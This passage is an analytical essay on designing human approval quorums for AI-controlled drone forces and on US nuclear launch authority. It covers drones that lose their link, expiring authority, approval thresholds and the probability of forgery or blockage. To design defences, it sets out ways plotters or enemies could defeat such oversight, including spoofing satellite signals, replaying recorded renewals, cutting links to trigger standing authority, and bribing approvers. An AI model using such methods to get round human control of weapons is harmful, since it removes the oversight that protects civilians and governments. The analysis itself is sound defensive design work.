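If nobody is corrupt, a threshold of four seems best for splits into two groups, since one group always has at least four of the seven members. But in a 4–3 split, a corrupt member of the larger group who has a hidden radio could sign one order with the other three in that group and a contradictory order with the three on the other side. A threshold of five, which the overlap rule requires, prevents this, but a 4–3 split then blocks every order.

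Where the approvers sit affects how easily an enemy can divide them. Suppose they work at three sites, with three people at one and two at each of the others, and a cable joins each pair of sites. Cutting one cable doesn't divide them, because messages can travel through the third site. If an order needs four approvals, an enemy must cut all three cables to block it, since isolating any single site leaves at least four people connected. If it needs five, cutting the two cables to the three-person site is enough. When the threshold is high, a fourth site or a backup radio link might therefore make orders harder to block than an eighth approver would.

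Even when only one group can issue orders, its orders reach only the drones on its side of the split. Suppose all seven approvers order an attack at noon, the network splits at one o'clock, and the group of four cancels the attack at two. Drones connected to the group of three do not receive the cancellation and keep attacking. No approver has done anything wrong, and no approval threshold would have prevented this. What happens next depends on how the drones behave when cut off.

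### Four things a cut-off weapon can do

A weapon without a communications link can stop, return to base, finish a task that the approvers have already authorized, or act on wider authority given in advance. Each option gives different opportunities to a foreign enemy and to a domestic plotter.

| Action when cut off | What an enemy gains by jamming | What a plotter gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
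| Stop | The attack ends, and he may capture the drone | He grounds drones that might have opposed him |
| Return to base | The attack ends, but the drone survives | The fleet gathers at a base he may control |
| Finish the authorized task | Little, if the drone can still find its target | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Act on wider authority | He may trick the drone into attacking the wrong target | Drones use force without a fresh order |

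An instruction to stop is clear for a gun on the ground, but a drone in the air has to come down somewhere. If it flies home, it needs to navigate, perhaps while the enemy jamming its link is also interfering with satellite signals, and it may lead the enemy to its base.

Letting a drone finish its task after it loses contact is easiest to justify when the task is nearly over. If contact is lost 12 seconds before the drone hits a marked tank, the facts have little time to change, but if it is lost six hours before the drone reaches an airfield, the two countries could agree a ceasefire in the meantime. The approvers could therefore specify, for each order, how long before impact a drone may lose contact and still continue.

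### Authority that expires

Approvers can also limit a weapon that loses contact by giving it authority that expires unless someone renews it, which computer scientists call a lease. Suppose a drone's authority to attack lasts six hours and the approvers renew it every hour. When an outage starts, the drone will have between five and six hours of authority left, so a short burst of jamming does not disarm it. If the approvers change their minds, they can stop renewing the authority, and every drone will lose it within six hours, including those that no message can reach.

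A lease also makes it safer to issue new orders after a network splits. If the approvers stop renewing an attack order at noon and wait until six, they can announce a ceasefire knowing that no cut-off drone still has authority to attack. If the order had no expiry time, they could never be sure of this.

A ten-minute lease would let an enemy disarm the fleet by jamming it for ten minutes, but a week-long lease would let a plotter who gets one order approved keep that order in force for a week by cutting the link. Five approvers also cannot examine and sign a renewal every hour, day and night. They could instead approve an order for at most three days and let a duty officer renew it hourly within that limit. A corrupt duty officer could then end the order early or keep it in force for the full three days, but no longer.

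The drone needs a reliable clock to determine when its authority has run out. Deliberate interference is a bigger problem than ordinary drift, since a typical quartz clock gains or loses only a second or two a day. If the drone takes the time from satellite signals, an enemy can fake them to set its clock forward and end its authority early, or a plotter can set the clock back to prolong an order that should have lapsed. The drone should therefore measure the lease with its own internal timer. If a power loss resets the timer, the drone should restart with no authority to attack.

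An internal timer creates another problem, known as replay. Someone could record a genuine renewal and broadcast it again the next day, and its signatures would still be valid. Numbering the renewals stops a drone from accepting the same one twice. But a plotter could jam a renewal so the drone never receives it, then broadcast his recording later.

The remedy is for the drone to send a fresh random number with each request. The approvers, or their duty officer, sign that number, and the drone counts the lease from the moment it sent the request. An old recording contains the wrong number, and a delayed reply gives the drone no extra time. But this requires a two-way link, and a drone that transmits may reveal its position. A submarine or a drone hiding near the front could use the method only occasionally, so it would need longer leases.

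### The jammer and the plotter

Whether a government lets a system keep acting after it loses the link depends on whom the government fears more. Engineers say the system fails closed if it must stop, and fails open if it may continue.

In Ukraine, a drone that aborted its attack when it lost its link would be little use against any vehicle with a good jammer, which is why both armies wanted drones that could finish an attack alone. The approval threshold makes no difference, because a jammer on a truck could stop the attack at the last moment even if all seven approvers had signed the order.

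Failing open is dangerous partly because links fail so often. A fallback for lost links might operate every day, while one designed for the destruction of a country's leadership may never operate. Suppose a fleet loses contact with 1,000 drones a day, and gaining wider authority when cut off leads one in a hundred to attack the wrong target. The fleet would make ten such mistakes a day, and an enemy could cause more by jamming drones near civilians.

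A plotter at home has more control over the link than a foreign enemy does. He may run the military network, which would let him choose when to cut the link and blame a technical fault. If drones over the capital have standing authority to "defend public order" when they lose contact, he can trigger that authority by cutting the link, without persuading any approver. He can also get approval for a modest operation and then cut the link so nobody can halt it.

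This would become easier if the Pentagon moved to the future targeting systems that NDTV described, which people would only monitor. A dead link prevents an attack that a person must approve, but an attack that a person only monitors continues without the monitor. A designer could correct this by requiring the monitor to keep sending a signal for the attack to proceed, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming that signal.

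Failing closed does not completely protect a government from plotters either. A general with human troops on his side could ground the drones that would defend the parliament by cutting their link. But the parliament would then face only the danger it faces today, with soldiers on both sides who can refuse orders. This seems much better than drones that attack without human approval, so drones used at home should fail closed. Abroad, there is a strong case for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already selected, provided the approval is recent. The case for letting it choose new targets is much weaker, except for interceptors that shoot down missiles.

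If a drone follows different rules at home and abroad and uses its position to choose between them, a plotter could fake satellite signals to make it behave as if it were across the border. It would be safer if the approvers chose the rules before take-off and the drone could not change them while cut off.

The rule would also have to cover agencies outside the armed forces. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2023 that Directive 3000.09 applied only to the Defense Department, not the CIA, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control. Otherwise, a plotter who found that the army's drones failed closed might look for police drones that did not.

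## Adding approvers from other branches to US nuclear launch authority

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Several reformers want to add approvers, some from outside the executive branch. Their proposals show what a second or third approver can protect against when the president is the person most likely to misuse the weapons.

### Why one person decides

Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, US commanders planned to drop another atomic bomb on 19 August. When President Truman learned of the plan, he told them not to use one without his explicit approval. In 1948 his National Security Council put the rule in writing, so that an elected civilian, not a general, would make the decision.

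Speed later became a second reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes a system built to carry out the president's decision quickly, since an incoming attack would leave him only minutes to make it.

A president would normally first consult the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and lawyers, but he can ignore their advice. His military advisers must then transmit the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a determined president could replace anyone who refused, as the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) points out.

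Near the end of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger tried to add an approver informally. He told officers not to act on an emergency order from the president without informing Schlesinger or the secretary of state. He had no legal power to impose this, so nobody knows whether the officers would have obeyed him.

Kos and Gibbons think that having to make the decision alone has sobered presidents and may have strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons first. This is hard to test because every president since Truman has had the same authority. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 offers firmer evidence for giving the president a veto. The Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a blockade. A quorum that could act without the president might have chosen the bombing. The main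 reforms avoid this danger by requiring other people's consent in addition to the president's.

### The proposals

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes requiring two certifications before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a designee, which would help if either were unreachable. The rule would not apply under enemy attack, and it sets no time limit.

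Betts and Waxman want to protect the president's power as well as limit it. Officers might disobey an order from the president alone if they doubted it, but they would have less reason to doubt one that two senior officials had certified. They would also have a firm legal basis for refusing an uncertified order. Requiring certification would make it harder for a hacker or an unhinged aide to inject a false order.

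In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair said the attorney general would certify that the attack was proportionate and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be enough. That comes close to judging whether the attack is wise. But the president appoints both certifiers and can dismiss them, so this three-of-three quorum protects against a rash order better than against a planned one.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which would prohibit spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Majorities in both chambers would have to agree, which could take days.

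The bill also changes who decides whether the rule applies. In the 2019 version, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the president determined whether an enemy had already launched a nuclear strike. The 2025 version requires the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm to him that a strike has taken place, so a president could not escape the rule just by asserting that an attack had begun. But a real attack might kill the two officials, and the bill does not mention deputies.

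Blair saw a weakness in any rule based on a declaration of war, since a war can last for years and the president may make a terrible decision long after the vote. Requiring Congress to expressly authorize nuclear strikes partly fixes this, but if Congress gave broad authorization in the first week of a war, the president could still order a strike three years later. An expiry date on the authorization would prevent this.

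Representative Scott Peters proposed a lighter check in *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*. The defense secretary would have to send congressional leaders a certificate that the decision was valid and legal, no more than seven days before the strike. The leaders could not veto the strike. Because seven days is a maximum, the secretary could comply by sending the certificate a minute before launch. The limit prevents the secretary from relying on an old certificate, but it doesn't guarantee Congress time to object.

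Another proposal, listed by the Arms Control Association, would require the president, the vice president and the Speaker of the House to agree. The president cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker, which makes them stronger approvers than cabinet members. The rule would work much better for first use, when aides have time to find the Speaker, than for a response to incoming missiles.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposes an option he calls "decide under attack" for responding to an apparent attack (*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, 2019). The president would order a response by submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles, but it would begin only after a few hours. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel it. If the attack was real and killed him, the response would go ahead.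 He could still order an immediate launch if he was certain.

This adds no approver, but it reduces the harm from waiting, because the president no longer has to launch at once to ensure retaliation. It also treats silence as consent, so a mistaken attack would follow if a false warning led to an order and the president or the command network then failed. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely unlikely, but it would be more likely if one intruder caused both the false warning and the network failure. Requiring evidence of nuclear explosions first, as Perimeter reportedly did, would reduce this danger.

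### What is known of Russia's procedure

In Arceneaux's account, Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff must act together, which implies a three-of-three quorum. Western writers often describe three briefcases, one for each man, but accounts differ on whether the minister and the chief can veto the president's order or only help to authenticate and transmit it. According to War on the Rocks, many nuclear states give a defence chief or general staff an important role, though the details are often unclear.

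Even if the other two officials can veto a launch, their veto may be weak in practice because the Russian president appoints them both. It would still stop someone who stole only the president's codes. Without more evidence about what happens when one of the three refuses, Russia is a poor test of whether a shared procedure restrains a leader.

### Speed, deterrence and the Constitution

According to a CSIS brief, critics argue that extra approvers could delay the response to an imminent attack and make allies and enemies doubt American threats. The usual reply is that a president who starts a nuclear war chooses when to start it, so he has time to consult. Suppose the defense secretary and attorney general each take ten minutes on average to answer, with the same exponential delays as in the missile-defence example. Both would answer within seven minutes only 25 per cent of the time, but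 within two hours more than 99.99 per cent of the time. First use can therefore require more approvals than retaliation.

The difficult case is a strike to prevent an enemy from launching. If satellites show crews fuelling nuclear missiles, a US nuclear strike would be a first use, but the United States might have only an hour to act. The Los Angeles Times article would exempt cases where a nuclear attack is truly imminent, which gives a president who wants to avoid consulting anyone a reason to exaggerate the threat.

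False alarms are a problem for the exemptions too. The Peters bill would not apply once US systems detected an incoming missile, according to congress.wiki's summary (2025), so a faulty warning could remove the second approver just when one was most needed. The Markey-Lieu bill instead requires confirmation that a nuclear strike has happened, which may rule out launching before the first warhead lands. That seems the better risk, because submarines can still retaliate afterwards.

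The deterrence objection is strongest when the United States threatens to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion of an ally. If Congress had to approve the strike, an enemy might hope it would refuse, and a public debate would give the enemy time to disperse its forces. Requiring approval from two certifiers meeting in secret instead would lessen both problems. It might even make the threat more believable, if Betts and Waxman are right that officers would hesitate to obey a president acting alone.

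Whether Congress can impose such rules is unsettled. Supporters point to its power to declare war, and opponents to the president's role as commander-in-chief. Congress can refuse to pay for nuclear weapons, but limits on the use of those already in the arsenal fall in what William Rehnquist, later chief justice, called "the most difficult area of all of the Constitution" (quoted in Mulligan, *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?*). The Markey-Lieu bill is written as a spending ban, but launching a missile the government already owns costs almost nothing, so in effect the bill limits the president's command of the arsenal.

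Courts might never settle the question. Mulligan notes in the same article that they have been reluctant to resolve disputes between Congress and the president over wartime powers. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive to adopt their rule voluntarily. This would avoid the dispute, but a later president could abolish the rule.

Events in 2026 showed that a congressional vote can do little without a way to enforce it. In June, both chambers directed President Trump to withdraw US forces from the war with Iran. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that this was the first time both had given a president such an order since the war powers law of 1973. Trump ignored the order, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. A statute on nuclear first use would have the force of law, which the resolution lacked,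 but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### What separate branches add to a quorum

None of these proposals includes all three branches of government. Suppose that a quorum of nine does, with three approvers each from the executive, the legislature and the courts, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. If any three can authorize an order, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.061 per cent. If the three signatures must come from different branches, a plotter needs a corrupt approver in every branch. The chance that a given branch has at least one is

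1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

and the chance that all three do is the cube of that, or about 0.020 per cent.

In the calculation so far, the branch rule is only about three times as safe as the any-three rule, but it helps far more when one cause corrupts a whole branch. If a president fills the executive's three seats with loyalists, those three can pass any order under the any-three rule. Under the branch rule, the president still needs a corrupt legislator and a corrupt judge, and the chance of both is 5.9 per cent squared, or about 0.35 per cent.

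However, any one branch can block every order if its three members refuse, whereas blocking takes seven people under the any-three rule. The table also includes two other rules for comparison. The figures in its absence column are based on each approver having an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable.

| Signatures needed | Enough corrupt approvers to forge | The same if the executive is captured | Too many approvers absent | Can one branch block? |
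|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of nine | 0.061% | 100% | 0.0003% | No |
| One from each branch | 0.020% | 0.35% | 0.30% | Yes |
| Any five of nine | 0.00004% | 0.57% | 0.09% | No |
| Two from each of any two branches | 0.0004% | 0.24% | 0.23% | No |

A plain five-of-nine rule gives nearly as much protection against a captured executive as the branch rule, because three loyalists are two signatures short. Most of the benefit therefore comes from spreading the seats among the branches, even if the rule for counting signatures ignores branches. The last two rules also ensure that any two quorums share at least one person, whereas under the first two, separate groups of three could honestly approve contradictory orders.

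Requiring one signature from each branch also helps guard against a president who controls both the executive's seats and the legislature's, an advantage the table does not show. His six approvers can meet either of the last two rules, but under the branch rule he still needs a judge. The chance that at least one of the three judges is corrupt is 5.9 per cent.

### Party loyalty and judges

Party loyalty can lead approvers in two branches to act together without bribery. When the Senate voted again on the Iran war in November 2026, the resolution failed 48 to 51, with three Republicans supporting it and one Democrat opposing it, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. After the June resolution passed, Trump confronted Republican senators at a lunch, and key members then changed their votes on a separate measure. Legislators who voted independently once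 may not do so again under pressure.

The effect of the same seats could change after an election. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. If the majority party filled all of the legislature's seats, the branch rule would do little to restrain a president whose party controlled Congress, and could paralyse one who faced a hostile Congress. Giving seats to both parties' leaders would make the effect vary less from one election to the next. If the rule also required an opposition signature, a president could not rely on his allies alone, but the opposition could block an order by itself.

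Federal judges are harder for a president to control because they serve for life and he cannot dismiss them. The Arms Control Association nevertheless calls a role for the Supreme Court in nuclear launches one of the more ludicrous ideas. Judges have no special knowledge of whether an attack would work, and they normally hear both sides before deciding. A judge who approved a strike could not credibly rule on its legality later. Many judges would probably also refuse the job, since courts are reluctant to enter wartime disputes.

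These objections are weaker for force used at home, where courts already review what the government does to its own citizens. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send National Guard troops into Chicago over the state's objections, as The Steady State and Curlee (2026) note in *Hold Fast*. Judges also approve search warrants at short notice, so within about an hour a duty judge could examine an order to deploy armed drones in a city. The judge should have to answer a narrow legal question, such as whether the law permits armed force in that place for that purpose.

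### When the order goes to an AI force at home

The nuclear reforms mostly guard against a president who acts rashly. An AI force used at home also needs safeguards against a president who plans carefully and has chosen his defense secretary and attorney general with the plan in mind. Certification by those two would add very little protection. Approvers from the legislature and the courts matter more, though such a president would also try to arrest or threaten them. Arrests would only block his own order, since it needs the approvers' signatures, but he could get genuine signatures by threatening them.

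Betts and Waxman's proposal relies on officers to refuse an order that lacks the required certificates, whereas drones would have to check the legislator's and judge's signatures themselves.

Giving each branch a veto suits most domestic orders, because a refusal usually keeps armed drones away. But if rebel soldiers attacked the parliament, they could stop the government from defending it with drones by capturing the court's three approvers. Requiring two signatures from each of any two branches would let the executive and legislature act without the court, but it would also let a president whose party controlled both send the drones against his opponents. If loyal human soldiers can defend the parliament, giving each branch a veto seems safer for domestic orders. The choice would be much harder for a country that had replaced most of its soldiers with drones.

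## Choosing the number of approvers and the threshold

After choosing which institutions will supply its approvers, a government must decide how many people to appoint and how many of them must sign. The counting bounds determine these numbers only if the government knows how many approvers will be corrupt or missing. At best, it can estimate how likely each failure is and weigh the harm each would do.

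Suppose each of n approvers is corrupt with probability p and unavailable with probability q, independently of the others. A corrupt approver will sign an illegitimate order. An unavailable approver fails to sign a legitimate order in time, perhaps because he is dead, has lost his key or wants to sabotage the order, so q includes any corrupt approvers who would refuse to sign legitimate orders.

A plotter can forge an order if at least m approvers are corrupt. The probability of this is

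Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. A legitimate order fails if at least n − m + 1 approvers are unavailable, which has probability

Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = n − m + 1 to n.

The table applies these formulas to five approvers, each with a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable.

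| Threshold | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.0078% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from three to four makes forgery about 100 times less likely and blockage about ten times more likely. In absolute terms, however, the chance of forgery falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while the chance of blockage rises by more than seven points. Whether to require the fourth signature depends on how much worse a forged order would be than a blocked one.

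### Putting a price on each failure

Let K compare what is at stake on each side:

K = (legitimate orders a year × harm from blocking one) / (attempted forgeries a year × harm from one that succeeds).

If the government issues ten legitimate orders for every attempted forgery, and a successful forgery does 1,000 times as much harm as a blocked order, K is 1/100. The best threshold is the one that minimizes

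chance of forgery + K × chance of blockage.

Raising the threshold from m to m + 1 matters in only two situations. If exactly m approvers are corrupt, it stops a forgery that would have succeeded. If exactly m are available, it blocks an order that would have passed. Both probabilities contain the factor C(n, m), which cancels, so the extra signature is worth requiring when

p^m (1 − p)^(n − m) > K q^(n − m) (1 − q)^m.

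Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in m gives

m < [n ln((1 − p)/q) − ln K] / ln[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)].

The government should keep raising m while this holds, so the best threshold is the right-hand side rounded up. For the five approvers in the table, the right-hand side is (11.41 − ln K)/6.09. It equals 1.87 when K is 1, 2.63 when K is 1/100 and 3.39 when K is 1/10,000, so the best thresholds are two, three and four.

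K enters only through its logarithm, which makes the answer fairly insensitive to it:

| Best threshold | Range of K |
|---|---|
| 1 | 205 to 90,000 |
| 2 | 0.46 to 205 |
| 3 | 1/950 to 0.46 |
| 4 | 1/420,000 to 1/950 |
| 5 | Below 1/420,000 |

The top of each range is 441 times the bottom. A government that estimated K at 1/100 could have underrated the danger of forgery ninefold, or overrated it fortyfold, and still have been right to require three signatures. Unanimity is best only if K is below 1/420,000, because when five people are each missing a tenth of the time, at least one of them is often missing.

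### Relays and committees

Engineers met this problem in electrical relays. A circuit with n switches closes if at least k of them close, and each switch can fail by staying open when told to close or by closing when it should stay open. In *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, Sah (1990) derived the exact rule for choosing k when one failure is worse than the other. The rule above is the same, with signing in place of closing. Earlier reliability work cited by Sah had mostly treated cases where both failures are equally bad and the circuit should close as often as it should stay open.

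Sah also proved that adding a component, here an approver, raises the unrounded threshold by more than p and less than 1 − q. With the figures used here the increase is 0.37, so the threshold should rise by about three for every eight extra approvers. A government that enlarged its panel but kept the old threshold would make forgery easier.

More absence does not always call for a lower threshold. With K at 1/10,000, the best threshold for five approvers is four, whether each is unavailable 10 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, that threshold would block 81 per cent of legitimate orders. This would be a very poor command system, but a lower threshold would be worse because forgery would do so much harm. The government needs more approvers, or approvers who are available more often.

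The same mathematics describes honest mistakes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies a committee that accepts an investment if at least k of its n members approve. A majority threshold is best if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and the expected loss from bad projects equals the expected gain from good ones. The threshold should be higher if bad projects are more common or do more damage.

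Sah and Stiglitz assume that the members want the same thing and differ only in judgment. A corrupt approver wants something else, but p can still include him. It should also include honest approvers who would believe a false briefing. A realistic p is therefore larger than the share of officials who would take a bribe, and it depends on how persuasive the plotter's story is.

They also compare members judging at the same time with members judging in turn. If everyone must approve, passing a proposal from one member to the next saves work, because later members never see what earlier ones reject. However, this is also the slowest arrangement. Routine changes to an AI system could be reviewed this way, but urgent orders should go to every approver at once.

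### How many approvers

If approvers failed independently, a government could make both failures as rare as it liked by adding approvers. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large enough committee makes almost no mistakes if the share of members who must agree lies between p and 1 − q, which in the example is between 2 and 90 per cent. In their model, the cost of having each member examine each proposal limits the committee's size.

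The next table uses the same p and q, sets K to 1/100 and applies the best threshold for each size. Its last column adds a 1 per cent chance that one event captures every approver.

| Approvers | Best threshold | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage | Forgery with a 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 2.8% | 1.12% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0078% | 0.86% | 1.008% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0005% | 0.27% | 1.0005% |
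| 9 | 5 | 0.00004% | 0.09% | 1.00004% |

Without the shared event, going from three approvers to nine makes forgery about 3,000 times less likely. With it, the chance barely moves.

The design also affects p. A briber who needs one signature will spend his whole budget on one official, whereas if he needs five, each bribe is worthless unless the other four succeed. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, a principal adds members to a panel of experts, even when they bring no new information, until bribing enough of them costs too much. The best committee is larger where officials are easier to bribe or the person seeking approval has more at stake. Someone planning a coup has a great deal at stake, which argues for more approvers and a higher threshold than a fixed p suggests.

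The same work finds that a principal may do better to keep the committee's membership secret, since a briber must then guess whom to approach. Secrecy would also make it harder for an enemy to kill the approvers. But it would be little use against a president who appointed them, and the public could not check that they were independent of him.

### One event that captures several approvers

The 0.0078 per cent chance of forgery under a three-of-five rule rests almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a plotter gains control of all five at once, perhaps through the software they sign with or the office that keeps their security files. The chance of forgery becomes

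0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000078 ≈ 1.008%,

about 130 times as high. Requiring all five signatures would reduce it only to 1.0000003 per cent, and would raise the chance of blockage to 41 per cent.

The risk of an event that captures every approver at once has almost no effect on the best threshold, because no threshold can stop such an event. The government should spend its money on reducing that risk, because halving it would do far more good than any change to the threshold (m) or the number of approvers (n). New approvers help only if the event would not capture them too.

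The threshold can still stop partial capture. Suppose three of the five approvers work in one ministry, and the 1 per cent event captures only them. A three-of-five rule fails whenever the event occurs. Thieves exploited this weakness at Ronin, where one break-in yielded five keys. Under a four-of-five rule, the plotter also needs one of the two outsiders, and the chance of forgery falls to 0.04 per cent.

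The shared risk can also be part of each approver's existing risk rather than an addition to it. Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from causes that affect every component at once. If each approver's total chance of being corrupt stays at 2 per cent, but a tenth of that comes from an event that corrupts all five, the chance of forgery at a threshold of three is about 0.21 per cent, 26 times the chance if the approvers were independent.

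Not knowing p has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a government is healthy and p is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is in serious trouble and p is 11 per cent. The average p is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least three of five approvers are corrupt is 0.11 per cent, about 15 times the figure in the first table, because the approvers tend to become corrupt together. A purge or a long war would change every approver's p at once.

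AI models used as approvers may share even more faults. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes panels of AI models to check changes to cloud computing systems. By default, it treats the failures of models from the same family as highly correlated, to the point where they may always fail together.

### A strike on one building

Blockage has the same problem. Suppose all five approvers work in one building, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a strike on it silences them all just before a legitimate order is needed. The chance of blockage under a three-of-five rule then rises from 0.86 to 1.8 per cent. Lowering the threshold to one would still leave it at 1.0 per cent.

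For an order to repel an invasion, 1 per cent is surely too low. The order is needed because a war has started, and an enemy who knows about the quorum would hit the building first. The next table assumes a 20 per cent chance that the enemy destroys the building with the most approvers. Approvers in other buildings are each unavailable 10 per cent of the time, as before.

| Approvers and threshold | Where they work | Blocked if he strikes | Blocked overall |
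|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | One building | 100% | 20.7% |
| Three of five | Three buildings (2, 2, 1) | 27% | 6.1% |
| Three of five | Five buildings | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Five of nine | Three buildings (3, 3, 3) | 11% | 2.4% |

Five approvers in five buildings block fewer orders than nine approvers in three buildings, although the nine are far harder to corrupt. If an order needs m of n approvers, a government must put at most n − m of them in each building to survive the loss of any one building. If an enemy can strike all five buildings in the same minute, spreading the approvers among them gives no protection against that attack.

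### Research on quorum availability

Computer scientists have studied blockage in much more depth than forgery. *The Load, Capacity, and Availability of Quorum Systems* measures how fragile a system is by the probability that its surviving members contain no quorum, which is the chance of blockage calculated here. This research usually requires any two quorums to overlap, so that the system cannot reach contradictory decisions. That requirement excludes a one-of-five rule, even though such a rule would be easier to satisfy.

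Peleg and Wool proved that, among systems that do qualify, a simple majority is the most available and a single decision-maker the least if each member is down less than half the time. When members are down more than half the time, the ranking reverses. Brooker (2021), in *Quorum Availability*, quotes the result and calls it "deeply deeply counter-intuitive". If a war left each approver unreachable 60 per cent of the time, one person could approve an order 40 per cent of the time, but a three-of-five quorum could do so only 32 per cent of the time. The larger group does worse because two added approvers are more likely to both be unreachable than to both be reachable.

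This seems to support handing command to one person in a devastating war, but the theorem leaves out corruption and assumes that members fail independently. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that when a large share of machines fail, they probably share a cause, such as a power cut, which is then "all that really matters". The practical advice is to treat each data centre as a unit that can fail. Nine machines split evenly across three data centres can lose a whole centre and one more machine and still have a majority.

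Measurements support this. In *Evaluating Quorum Systems over the Internet*, Amir and Wool recorded the crashes and lost connections of 14 university computers at two sites in Israel for about six months. Exactly seven of the computers were down together 2.48 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, that figure would have rounded to 0.00 per cent. Because failures tended to coincide, all 14 were also working more often than predicted, 49 per cent of the time rather than 39.

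One power failure stopped every computer for 12 minutes, even though the sites were 50 km apart. The network was also split into two or more groups for over 6.5 per cent of the time.

These failures overturned the theoretical ranking. The 14 computers lacked a working majority 2.97 per cent of the time, while the most reliable single machine was down only 1.25 per cent of the time. Using a majority of the six machines at one site did slightly better, at 1.12 per cent, but computers at the other site lost access whenever the link between the sites failed. Concentrating approvers in one reliable place may likewise help in peacetime, when the main threat is a broken link, but be disastrous once someone can bomb that place.

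Amir and Wool also tried giving more votes to more reliable machines, as theory recommends. This only cut the time without a quorum from 2.97 to 2.81 per cent. Their formula would give an approver who is unreachable 1 per cent of the time about twice the vote of one who is unreachable 10 per cent of the time. That gain seems too small to justify weighted votes in a command quorum, since they would also make the more reliable approver about twice as valuable to a briber.

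The figures from fourteen university computers in the 1990s show that a calculation assuming independent failures can be badly wrong even when nobody is attacking the system. They don't show how often ministers would fail together, because these computers are a poor substitute for officials.

### A schedule for three kinds of order

The rule can still give a starting point for different orders to an AI force. Suppose a government has seven approvers, each with a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. For defensive fire, it could ask them to approve each shot or to approve standing rules under which the weapons fire by themselves, so the next table lists both. The figures in the last two columns are calculated from the other figures, which are all assumptions.

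| Order | Time to answer | q | Legitimate orders per attempted forgery | Harm of a forgery relative to a blockage | K | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defensive shot | 1 minute | 40% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Standing rule for defensive fire | 1 week | 2% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Offensive operation | Several hours | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 1/100 | 4 |
| Domestic deployment | 1 day | 5% | 1 | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 5 |

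The 40 per cent for a single shot comes mostly from the 37 per cent chance of missing a one-minute deadline in the missile-defence example. If approvers have a week, only the corrupt ones are assumed to withhold their signatures, so q equals p. The table treats illegitimate domestic orders as about as common as legitimate ones because a healthy government would rarely need to send armed drones into its own cities.

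A threshold of zero means that nobody approves the individual shot. When seven approvers have a minute to answer and missiles are far more common than plots, waiting for even one reply does more harm than it prevents. People instead approve the standing rule that authorizes the shots, and the rule needs four signatures. A government might reasonably require five, because one rule may authorize thousands of shots.

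The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Order | As assumed | K 100 times larger | K 100 times smaller | p raised to 10% | q doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defensive shot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing rule | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Offensive operation | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Domestic deployment | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

None of these changes moves a threshold by more than one signature. Someone who thought a coup 100 times less harmful would require four signatures for domestic deployment, the same number as for an attack abroad. Changing one assumption about either order can make the two thresholds equal, but it never makes the threshold for domestic deployment lower. The ranking of the two thresholds is therefore more trustworthy than any single number in the schedule.

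The formula also leaves out contradictory orders. Under a four-of-seven rule, a single corrupt approver can get two contradictory orders approved by signing both, so offensive operations need five signatures if the fleet is spread over several bases. Absences would then block 2.6 per cent of these operations instead of 0.27 per cent.

For domestic deployment, independence is the least believable assumption, because the most likely plotter is the president, who appointed some of the approvers. If the executive holds three of the seven seats and there is a 1 per cent chance that all three are captured together, the best threshold rises from five to six, with the other assumptions unchanged. Absences would then block 4.4 per cent of legitimate orders, and any two approvers could block an order by refusing it.

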